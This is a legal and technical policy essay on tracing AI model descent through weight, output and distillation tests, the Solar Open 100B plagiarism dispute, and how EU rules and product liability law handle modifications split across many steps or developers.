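When a declaration is missing or disputed, investigators can compare the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for cases where the weights of both models are available. It tests the assumption (the null hypothesis) that the two models started from independently chosen random weights.

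The test uses the order of a model's hidden units, small calculating elements that each have their own row of weights. A layer contains thousands of them, and their order makes no difference to the model's answers. If two developers train models separately, the fifth unit in one has no more in common with the fifth unit in the other than with any other unit. Fine-tuning, however, normally leaves each unit in its place. The test has four steps:

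1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the paired units' positions.
4. Convert this into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the null hypothesis is true, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

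The rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / [h(h² − 1)],

where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. Suppose a layer has five units. If each matches the unit in the same position, every d is 0 and r is 1. If units 1 to 5 match units 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, the squared differences add up to 22 and r is 1 − 132/120, or −0.1. The first result suggests common descent, while the second is what one might expect by chance. Real layers have so many units that chance is very unlikely to produce a high correlation.

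Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The test gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was made from Llama 2 through two rounds of fine-tuning on a total of 750 billion tokens, 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2's original training used. So the test can detect descent even when the added training exceeds the European one-third threshold.

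The p-values are exact under the test's assumptions about training. A court could set a threshold of one in a million and expect the test to wrongly link independent models only that often. Training two models on the same data should not cause a false match either. When the researchers did this from different random starting weights, the test found no sign that the models were related.

Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling its hidden units, which doesn't change the model's answers. The researchers therefore designed a second version that shuffling can't fool. In many language models, each unit has two sets of weights that must stay together for the model to work. The second version pairs one model's units with the other's, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets together, so it doesn't affect whether the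 pairings agree. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but it separated related from unrelated models just as clearly. It also works on models of different sizes, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had probably kept when making the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. Both would link B's model to F's, though B and F each started from A's model and neither used the other's work. Reconstructing a whole family tree, the subject of *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), is therefore harder than finding relatives. Similarity also can't show which of two models came from the other, so investigators need another clue, such as release dates. A merge doesn't fit into an ordinary tree because it has more than one parent.

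### A test that compares answers

Weights are often unavailable, for instance when a company offers a modified model only as an online service. Nikolić and colleagues need only the models' answers. They give each model random unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record the next token. They calculate how often the suspected parent and child produce the same token.

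There is no fixed level of agreement that proves descent. Among the pre-trained models in one of their collections, two models agreed on 33 percent of prompts on average, but two separately trained versions of GPT-2 agreed on 64 percent. The researchers therefore also compare the child with control models that are not its parents. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspected parent agrees with the child no more often than the control does. The usual statistic for comparing two such shares is

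z = (parent's share − control's share) / √[2m(1 − m) / T],

where m is the average of the two shares and T is the number of prompts. Suppose the suspected parent agrees with the child on 50 percent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 40 percent. Then z is about 4.5, and a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in a million. With only 100 prompts, z would be 1.4 and the gap could easily be luck. The suspected parent must significantly outperform every control, after a correction for making several comparisons.

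Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections of models from Hugging Face, one with 100 derived models and the other with 383. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 percent of the pairs it identified were correct. Using more prompts helped it find more pairs but also made it more likely to mistake ordinary similarity for descent. In the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of true pairs found from 56 to 77 percent and lowered the share of identifications that were correct from 95 to 92 percent.

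The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55 percent of identifications were correct in one collection and under 10 percent in the other. Random controls can mislead because a medical model, for example, may resemble any other medical model more than it resembles general-purpose ones.

When the researchers named a single suspected parent in advance, almost every identification was correct. But the wrong suspects in that experiment were chosen at random. In a real dispute, the accuser usually picks a model because it looks similar, so false accusations would probably be more common.

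A newer test, described in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), looks for inherited mistakes. It uses multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, and on which unrelated models seldom choose the same wrong answer. It then counts how often the suspect model repeats those answers. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8 percent of related pairs and wrongly linked 1 percent of unrelated ones.

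Even a 1 percent error rate is high for a search through a large library. An investigator who compared E's model with 1,000 unrelated models could expect about ten false matches. Such a search can produce leads, but each one needs further evidence.

### Finding a distilled model's teacher

Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a student and its teacher as independent if they started from different random weights. Tracing distillation therefore requires another kind of test. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate, for each teacher,

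score = earlier version's loss − student's loss.

A high score means the student has become better at predicting that teacher's answers. For example, if its loss on one teacher's answers fell from 1.2 to 0.9 and its loss on another's fell from 1.0 to 0.95, the scores are 0.3 and 0.05, which points to the first teacher.

The researchers trained 24 students themselves and kept the 19 that performed better than their base models. The method picked the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. It also picked the right one out of ten for all seven public models in its main real-world test. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. When the researchers left out the comparison with an earlier version and judged only by how well the student predicted each teacher's answers, they never identified two of the three teachers in the controlled experiments.

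It is harder to tell whether the candidates include the teacher. The researchers test this against the null hypothesis that the gap between the two highest scores is no larger than a threshold, which they set using students with known teachers. The test detected 13 of the 19 cases of distillation and produced no false positives when the researchers removed the true teacher from the list. But when they set the threshold without any examples from that teacher, the test misidentified another model as the teacher in 5 of the 19 cases. Investigators would also lack such examples if the teacher were new or unfamiliar.

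The method also failed completely on the public models when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so outsiders may be unable to run the test. The teacher's developer is better placed because it can see the reasoning and may have records of the student's questions. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a procedure in which the developer gives these records to an auditor, who runs the test. Using an auditor is sensible because the accuser would otherwise judge its own evidence.

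A developer can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its model's text. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), student models trained on watermarked text reproduced the pattern. The detector flagged 79 to 81 percent of their texts, compared with about 1.4 percent of texts from students whose teacher had no watermark. A watermark cannot help trace models trained on answers collected before the developer added it.

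### How far the tests cover the chain

| Test | What the investigator needs | Null hypothesis | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | Independent random starting weights | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the models and controls | Parent agrees with child no more than a control does | Found 80–90% of true pairs; 90–95% of identifications correct |
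| *Stemma* | Source model's probabilities, suspect's answers | None stated; uses a cutoff | Found 87.8% of related pairs, with 1% false matches |
| Rawat and colleagues | Student's probabilities, an earlier version, teachers' answers | Gap between top scores is no larger than a threshold | Detected 13 of 19; 0 to 5 false accusations |

The evidence is best for fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues detected the shared parts of a hybrid model that took some of its layers from Mistral 7B, but their main experiments don't give error rates for averaged merges or quantized models. Nikolić and colleagues don't break down their results by type of modification. Quantization rounds each weight only slightly, so a weights test should usually still work, though this is an expectation, not a measured result. For merges, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a method that returns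 a group of models and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the group includes every true relative among the candidates.

In the chain from A to E, investigators could probably link B's and C's models to A's by their weights. Weights could not link D's student to those earlier models, because it contains none of A's weights. Investigators could try to identify the student's teacher, but A's, B's and C's models may answer too similarly to tell apart. Errors also accumulate. A test that detected each of four links 87.8 percent of the time, independently of the others, would detect all four only 59 percent of the time.

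### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

A dispute in South Korea shows how easily a comparison of weights can mislead. The government was funding several companies to develop AI models from scratch. On January 1, 2026, Seokhyun Ko, head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that one of these models, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, derived from GLM-4.5-Air by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If true, this would have broken the project's rules. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko had found 96.8 percent similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer.

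The next day, Upstage disclosed the model's entire training record at a public session broadcast live. Ko apologized on January 3 for making the accusation before checking it further.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* traces the error to the original analysis's use of cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive, so almost any two models score highly. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average first gives the ordinary correlation, which is −1 for these lists.

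| Pair of models | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The comparison with Phi is the kind of control that Nikolić and colleagues require. It removed the evidence for the accusation but didn't prove that Solar was independent. Sionic AI notes that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 percent of such a model and cannot settle the question alone. Upstage's training record was better evidence because it showed how the company made the model. The science ministry later confirmed that Upstage had met the requirement to train its own weights, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

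In the same project, the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for using another developer's encoders, the parts of a model that process images and sound, without training them further. Naver disclosed this in its own technical report, so the dispute was over how much the borrowing mattered. Asia Business Daily reports that Naver compared the vision encoder to an "optic nerve" that only converts images into signals the model can interpret. Critics thought the encoder was too important for the model to count as independent.

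### What descent adds to the other tests

Even a perfect record would show only who changed a model and in what order, not whose change made it dangerous. The record for A to E would look the same whether the dangerous knowledge came from A's training or B's data, and whether E damaged the model's refusals or left them intact. Making everyone in the record liable would punish developers for harmless changes, and always holding the last developer liable would often punish someone who only compressed the model.

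The main use of a descent record is to make the other tests possible. A behavioral comparison needs the right baseline. If investigators know that C merged B's model with F's, they can test all three models and discover that the danger appeared only in the merge. Without the record, they might compare C's model with A's and blame C for everything that B and F had added. A compute threshold also depends on the record, because a modifier who hides the base model can pass off someone else's training as their own. A regulator can also use descent records to add up small changes by several people, though whether it should is a separate question.

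Signed records can also show what each party had reason to know. If B's record warns that its data includes dangerous material, C and E can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable. If B's record omits the warning, B is more to blame, and C and E are less to blame. A statistical test cannot provide this evidence because it detects a relationship between models, not what one developer told another.

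### Objections to mandatory records

A law could require anyone who publishes a modified model to name its direct parents, give their hashes, describe the type of change and sign the statement. Many modifiers are individuals who publish under pseudonyms, and a public register of their legal names could expose them to harassment or to hostile governments. They could instead sign with a consistent key, while a hosting site held their identity and disclosed it only under a court order. They would still have to trust the site, so it makes sense to demand verified identities only where the potential harm is serious.

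Companies may reasonably object that records of their training data and methods would reveal trade secrets. These details can be valuable, and most users don't need to see them. A company could keep them private and publish only a hash of them. In a dispute, it would give the details to a neutral examiner, who could use the hash to check that nobody had altered them since, though not that they were truthful in the first place. Upstage opened its whole training record to the public within a day, but a company should not have to do that whenever a competitor accuses it.

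A company has a weaker case for keeping the parent model's identity secret. Disclosing it may be commercially embarrassing, but customers need it to find out whether a known fault affects them, and later modifiers need it to choose the right safety tests.

Open-source supporters may object that paperwork would discourage volunteers, since someone who quantizes thousands of models could not reasonably write a detailed report on each. But the conversion program already reads the parent file, so it could record its hash and the method automatically. Fuller records could be limited to companies and to models with many downloads.

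The objection that people who want to hide a model's origin will lie is harder to answer. Statistical tests make lying riskier, but only if someone has a reason to run them, and they are weakest for distilled models. A missing record should therefore prompt an investigation, but it should not count as proof of wrongdoing, because honest volunteers also forget to fill in forms.

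## Splitting one modification into many small steps

A modifier who would exceed a threshold with one large change may stay below it with several small ones. A company could divide its training into steps, or several companies could agree to do one part each. Unrelated developers could also produce a large change together without knowing what the others did. An aggregation rule adds small modifications together before applying the threshold. It has to specify which modifications to combine, which is easy when one company made them all but hard when unrelated developers did.

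### Dividing the compute

A's model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so under the European one-third rule a modifier can use just under 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. Suppose eight modifiers each use that much, each starting from the previous version. Including the original training, the total is then nearly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, yet no single step meets the one-third criterion.

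Five steps are enough if "the original model" in the rule means the version that each modifier received. The second modifier then starts from a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP behind it and can add almost 1.33 × 10^24. The limit grows by a third each time, so after five steps the total is just under

3 × 10^24 × (4/3)^5 = 1.26 × 10^25.

| Steps | Total if each step is just under a third of A's compute | Total if each step is just under a third of the running total |
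|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 5 | 8 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| 7 | Just under 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 8 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |

Unrelated developers are unlikely to do this by accident. Taking A's model to 10^25 FLOP would cost about $23 million at the computing price used earlier and require more than 230,000 modifications of B's size, while the longest lineages on Hugging Face have about 40 generations. Splitting compute is therefore mainly a way for well-funded companies to avoid duties on purpose.

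When a single company splits a modification into steps, the natural response is to add them up. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep track of their changes in case several small ones together amount to a new model. The guidelines do not clearly require this, but the limit would be pointless if a company could restart the count with every training run. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a 15 percent threshold that does count steps together, though they leave open whether steps by unrelated developers count.

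The guidelines partly address cooperation between developers. If one party has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market, the European Commission treats that party as the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. These examples are about whole models, but the same reasoning would prevent a company from avoiding provider status by hiring eight contractors to each do one step of a modification.

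### The EU's draft rule on combined compute

The Commission once considered a rule that would have covered strangers too. It appeared in April 2025 in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, a draft from the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under section 3.2.2, the AI Office would have presumed that a modifier was the provider of a systemic-risk model in either of two cases:

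1. The original model already posed systemic risk, and the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP.
2. The original model did not pose systemic risk, but its training compute and the modification's came to more than 10^25 FLOP together. The modifier also had to know the original figure, or be someone who could reasonably be expected to know it.

The AI Office explained that in the second case nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risks, because the original developer had no duty to. The modifier would have had to assess the whole model, not just the changes. Hacker and Holweg approve of this rule because it would stop companies from avoiding their duties by "fragmenting the development process across multiple actors". In the eight-step chain, the rule would have applied to the eighth modifier.

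The guidelines that the European Commission adopted in July 2025 dropped the combined-compute rule and changed the one-third threshold. The adopted threshold is a third of the original model's compute, while the draft's was a third of a fixed amount. Hacker and Holweg describe the draft as if it used the adopted version's threshold. For the duties of an ordinary provider, the draft's fixed amount was 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the AI Office proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose, so the limit was roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Taking A's model to 10^25 FLOP in steps below that limit would have required more than 2,000 steps. For a model of A's size, the new threshold therefore made splitting much easier, even apart from the loss of the combined-compute rule.

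The combined rule also had weaknesses. It applied only when a chain crossed 10^25 FLOP. If the base model was already above that level, any number of modifiers could each have added just under a third of 10^25 FLOP without triggering the rule. The rule also put the full duties on whoever took the last step. If earlier modifiers had brought the total to just below 10^25 FLOP, someone who fine-tuned the model as lightly as B did could have become responsible for assessing the whole model.

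The exception for modifiers who could not know the original compute would have given a company planning to split its training a reason to keep the figures secret from its successors. The adopted rule instead puts A's successors at a disadvantage if they don't know the original compute, because it lowers their threshold from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Other European powers

The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could also respond to splitting by arguing that the step past 10^25 significantly changes the model. This argument is weak if the Commission compares the eighth version with the seventh, because the last step adds only about a tenth to the total compute. It is much stronger if the Commission compares the eighth version with A's original, because the eight steps together used more than two and a half times as much compute as A did.

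The rules for counting compute also help, because the cumulative total includes the compute used to train any existing weights a developer builds on. The final model in the eight-step chain therefore exceeds 10^25 FLOP however many parties trained it, and the AI Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. But the resulting duties fall on a provider. A is the provider only of its own smaller model, so if none of the modifiers counts as a provider, nobody has to carry out the duties for the final model.

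The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the AI Act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, a standard it expects to rise over time. A model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP may no longer come close to meeting that standard. Designation would not solve the problem of the missing provider either.

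The Commission could also use its enforcement powers to demand training records from a company it suspects of splitting a modification. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and expects to use formal powers when those discussions are not enough. That approach suits a few known companies better than a chain of pseudonymous volunteers.

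These powers are probably enough to deal with a single company that deliberately splits its training, or a group with an identifiable coordinator. They don't adequately cover developers who modify a model independently of one another, but such cases are rare for now because large training runs are expensive.

### Dividing a change in behavior

Splitting a modification into many small steps makes it much easier for strangers to produce a large change in behavior, because each step may take very little compute. Whether a behavioral test detects the change depends on the test's baseline. A test with a fixed baseline compares each new version with the base model, while one with a rolling baseline compares it only with the previous version.

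Suppose ten people modify A's model in turn, and each raises the share of harmful requests it answers by half a percentage point, so that the share goes from 1 to 6 percent. If the law tolerates an increase of half a point, all ten pass under a rolling baseline, which compares each version with the one before it, but the second modifier already fails under a fixed baseline, which compares each version with A's original. A relative limit has the same problem with a rolling baseline, since ten increases of 20 percent each multiply the original rate by 6.2.

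The fixed baseline also makes the change easier to detect. About 210 prompts per model are enough to distinguish a rate of 1 percent from a rate of 6 percent, according to the formula for comparing two rates with 5 percent significance and 80 percent power.

| Comparison | Change in harmful answers | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| First version with A's model | 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| Tenth version with the ninth | 5.5% to 6% | 34,000 |
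| Tenth version with A's model | 1% to 6% | 210 |

The last step needs more prompts than the first because random variation is greater when harmful answers are more common. Testing all ten steps separately would take about a thousand times as many prompts as the single comparison from beginning to end. If the first modifier used only 210 prompts, they would have about a 7 percent chance of detecting the increase.

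If modifiers must prove that any increase is below the tolerance, splitting requires more testing but is still possible. If each step raises the rate by a quarter of a percentage point and the tolerance is half a point, the first modifier needs about 28,000 prompts per model for a good chance of passing. With enough prompts, that modifier and the next 19 can all pass honestly, by which time the rate has reached 6 percent.

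However, a fixed baseline has a serious drawback, because it shows that the model has become more dangerous but not who made it so. Someone who quantizes the tenth version without changing its behavior still fails the test, because the model is five points worse than A's. So does someone who repairs some of the damage and brings the rate down from 6 to 4 percent.

The best solution is to use both baselines. A comparison with the base model can show whether anyone needs to investigate. If it reveals a large change, investigators can compare neighboring versions to find out where the change happened. The ten half-point increases add up to the full five points, so these comparisons account for the whole change. Comparing every pair of neighbors takes more testing, but it is necessary only for the few chains that differ greatly from the base model.

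If someone had carried out a full safety assessment of a later version, it would make little sense to keep using A's model as the baseline. A regulator could instead use the last fully assessed version. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this, because its rules on reference models usually prevent a company from justifying each version by pointing to a previous one that the company never fully assessed.

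Aviation has a similar rule. Williams and colleagues explain that anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must obtain a supplemental certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the original design. For an extensive redesign, regulators may require a new certificate. This keeps small changes tied to an approved design while letting the baseline change when someone has justified it.

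Regulators must also decide what to compare. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses measuring changes either in a model's overall pattern of capabilities or in its answers to individual questions. It also considers indirect measures, such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. Comparing individual answers helps detect slow drift, because a model's average score can stay level while the model gets safer on one subject and more dangerous on another.

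Even good tests will miss steps whose effects appear only later. If B adds dangerous knowledge but leaves the refusals in place, B's step may not change the model's answers. The whole increase in dangerous answers then appears when E removes the refusals, so a rolling baseline attributes it to E.

### Longer records

If a modification is split into ten steps, investigators must trace ten links instead of one. This takes only a little more work if every modifier signs a statement naming the previous version. The signed statements may also show that the split was deliberate, since a company that completes eight training runs, each just below the legal limit, will have trouble explaining the pattern as a coincidence.

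But a longer record is more likely to have a gap. If each of ten modifiers declares the parent model 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the record is complete only 60 percent of the time. At 90 percent, this falls to 35 percent. A single gap can hide every earlier step, because later modifiers may mistake an altered model for a new base model. They would then start counting compute from the wrong point and use the wrong model as their baseline.

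Comparing weights can partly solve this problem, because investigators can compare the final version directly with A's model without the versions in between. The comparison depends on how much the weights have changed in total, not on the number of steps. A match shows that the two models share an origin, but it does not show who made each change.

A single distillation hides the chain more than many rounds of fine-tuning do. If nobody declares the distillation, both the compute count and the evidence in the weights go back only to the student model. Comparing the models' behavior still works, but investigators first have to work out which teacher to compare the student with.

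EU food law requires each business in a supply chain to keep records of who supplied a product and which businesses it sold the product to, a principle known as "one step back, one step forward". Williams and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could borrow this principle. Only the step back suits models with downloadable weights, because B can easily record that its model came from A's, but A may have no way of knowing who downloaded its file.

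### How splitting changes the shares

Splitting a modification also affects each party's share of the responsibility. When A supplies dangerous knowledge and E removes the refusals, each has a Shapley share of one half. If three parties do E's work instead, and all their steps are necessary, there are four necessary contributors and each has a share of one quarter.

A's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4 although A did nothing differently. The three parties who removed the refusals now have 3/4 between them, compared with E's original 1/2. If ten parties had divided the work, A's share would have been 1/11. A court that used these shares to divide compensation would charge A less just because more people were involved later.

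The court could avoid this by treating the three parties as a group. It would first give half to A and half to the group, then divide the group's half equally, so that each member gets 1/6 of the total. The game theorist Guillermo Owen published a general version of this method in 1977. The method works well if E hired the other two, but if the three were strangers, the court would need another reason to group them.

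The scores that Zhang and colleagues calculate for training stages do not have this problem. Each score is a sum over individual updates, so the total for a period of training is the same however many parties share the work. If E's training has a score of 0.9, three parties who each do part of the same training might score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and A's score does not change. The scores can still be inaccurate measures of the actual harm.

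The but-for test can also fail when a modification is split into small steps. Suppose a model counts as dangerous once it answers 4 percent of harmful requests. The original model answers 1 percent, and ten modifiers each add half a percentage point, although six would have been enough. None of the ten is a but-for cause, because the model would still have been dangerous if any one of them had left it unchanged. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each modifier a degree of responsibility of 1/5, since four other modifiers' steps would have to be removed before that modifier's step became decisive.

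### Parfit's Harmless Torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the moral side of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and every turn increases the victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. By the end, the victim is in severe pain, and the torturer has clearly done something terrible.

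In the second version, each torturer presses a button that turns each of the thousand victims' switches once. The victims end up in the same pain as in the first version, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse, so each could claim to have harmed nobody. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers. The first version resembles one company dividing its own modification into small steps, and the second resembles many parties making one small change each.

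Parfit thought the torturers' excuse fails because a pain can become worse even if the person feeling it cannot notice the difference. He also argued that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He added the condition that the people involved must know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will act in the same way.

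Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 that there must be a noticeable difference somewhere. If someone asked the victim after every turn how much it hurt, the answer would have to change at some point. A torturer who doesn't know which turn will change the answer should count the expected harm of each turn. Julia Nefsky objected that the victim could give a different answer without feeling any different. If so, there may be no decisive turn, and Kagan's calculation doesn't explain what each torturer did wrong.

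In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. This argument applies to companies that agree to split a modification, but not to strangers who have no common project.

The case of the ten modifiers is easier than Parfit's in one respect, because each modifier's effect is not negligible. An increase of half a percentage point is hard to detect with a small test, but if users make a million harmful requests, the model answers 5,000 more of them. Even a modifier who never measured the increase cannot claim to have made no difference.

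Parfit's condition about knowledge still matters for blame. Cooperating modifiers know what the others are doing, while a stranger may reasonably think that a small change to A's model will stay small. A good record weakens this excuse, because if it shows that earlier modifiers have already raised the rate from 1 to 5 percent, the next person can see that another increase would add to theirs.

### Rules against splitting in other fields

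American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must combine cash transactions made on the same day if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person. Federal law also makes it a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. Neither rule combines the deposits of unrelated customers.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. The defendant, a gambler, had paid part of a casino debt with cashier's checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000. Congress changed the law later that year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that a person was trying to avoid the report. A similar rule for AI would work against a company whose emails describe a plan to stay below the threshold, but it would not cover strangers whose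 small modifications happen to add up to a large one.

EU merger law has a more mechanical rule. If the same parties carry out two or more transactions within two years that each transfer control of part of a business, the Commission can treat them as one merger without proof that they were planned together. The rule is easy to apply, but parties can avoid it by waiting until the two years have passed, and it does not cover transactions with new parties.

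EU environmental law requires countries to assess projects that are likely to have significant effects on the environment, though for many kinds of project they can set a size below which no assessment is needed. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered Ireland's threshold of 50 hectares for peat extraction. No peat project in Ireland had ever been assessed, even though many small ones were destroying valuable bogs. The Court ruled that Ireland could not set thresholds without considering the cumulative effect of projects.

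In *Commission v Spain* (2004), the Court rejected the argument that a 13-kilometer section of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona was too short to need an assessment, because accepting it would let a country avoid the law by building a long railway in short sections. Neither this judgment nor the Irish peat judgment depended on proof that anyone had meant to evade the rules. The sections of the Spanish railway belonged to one larger project, while the Irish peat projects had to be considered together because of their combined effect on the bogs.

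The Irish case is the best analogy for developers who are strangers to each other, since separate landowners can destroy a bog without any agreement between them. For AI models, a shared line of descent could replace the shared location, because changes accumulate when one developer builds on another's version. If B and F modify separate copies of A's model, there is no reason to add their changes together unless C merges the copies, because until then neither copy contains both changes.

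Environmental authorities can consider existing projects before permitting another one, but nobody has to approve an ordinary modified model before its release, and modifiers may not know the model's full history. A rule that adds together changes made by unrelated developers would therefore need reliable records of which model each version was built from, and someone to total the changes. A hosting site could do some of this automatically if modifiers reported their compute and test results in a standard form.

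The rule should also avoid making everyone whose step counts toward the total responsible for the whole chain. All steps could count, but only a modifier whose own step exceeded some minimum would have to assess the model. If the minimum were 1 percent of the base model's training compute, B would be exempt, because its step used only a thousandth of that minimum. If many small steps together crossed the threshold, a regulator or public laboratory could assess the model instead. Basing this exemption on compute alone would be unsafe, because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute.

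Williams and colleagues suggest closing that loophole by also regulating modifiers who knowingly alter safeguards or have other reasons to believe that a change could create an unacceptable risk. They think a mixture of specific and general criteria would be relatively hard to game. A company that divides a dangerous modification into ten steps would not escape regulation, because it still knows what it is doing. An unrelated developer with no reason to suspect a danger would remain exempt, but a comparison with a fixed baseline could still show that the model needs attention.

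### The three tests compared

| Test | Steps by one party | Steps by cooperating parties | Steps by strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share, each step alone | Misses the total | Misses the total | Misses the total, but large totals are unlikely |
| Compute share, steps added together | Detects the total | Detects the total if the parties' links are known | Detects the total if records are complete, but may burden the last modifier unfairly |
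| Behavior, rolling baseline | Can miss gradual change | Can miss gradual change, but large tests show who caused it | Can miss gradual change, but large tests show who caused it |
| Behavior, fixed baseline | Detects the total cheaply | Detects the total, but not each party's part | Detects the total, but may blame someone who changed nothing |
| Provenance | Shows the steps unless the party hides one | Shows the steps, but one party can break the record for all | Shows the steps, but careless gaps are likely |

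## Shared responsibility: product liability and the original developer's duties

The law can let a victim claim from several developers and leave them to divide the cost, so it does not have to find a single point at which responsibility passes from one developer to the next. It can also require the original developer to prepare for changes that others will make. European product liability law already lets victims claim from more than one manufacturer, and from December 9, 2026, it will expressly cover software.

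### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985, requires manufacturers to pay for the harm their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

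Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. If someone used E's model to break into a bank's computers, the bank could not claim under the directive.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and the old law still governs earlier ones. Most of today's base models therefore fall under the old law. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a version made next year from an old base model can fall under the new rules.

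Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and twelve that had taken only first steps or made no visible progress. Germany passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Where a country is late, a victim generally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

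It is unclear whether a file of weights counts as a product. The recitals to the European Union's directive, which are introductory paragraphs explaining its binding articles, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. But they don't count mere information, such as e-books and source code, as a product, and they don't mention weights. Weights seem closer to software than to an e-book, because a computer runs them to produce results.

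It is also unclear whether product liability covers harm that results from a model's advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also just information. The victim could reply that a failure to refuse is a fault in the software that produced the answer. That seems the better argument, but no court has yet had to decide the question under the new directive.

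### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as a manufacturer. Courts must first look to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
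2. It raises the risk, or makes the product dangerous in a new or different way.

These conditions don't depend on compute. If E removes a model's refusals with ten examples, the level of risk rises and E can become a manufacturer. The European Commission's one-third criterion comes from non-binding guidelines about a different set of duties, so E would have only a weak argument that the criterion is the relevant threshold in product safety law and that E is far below it.

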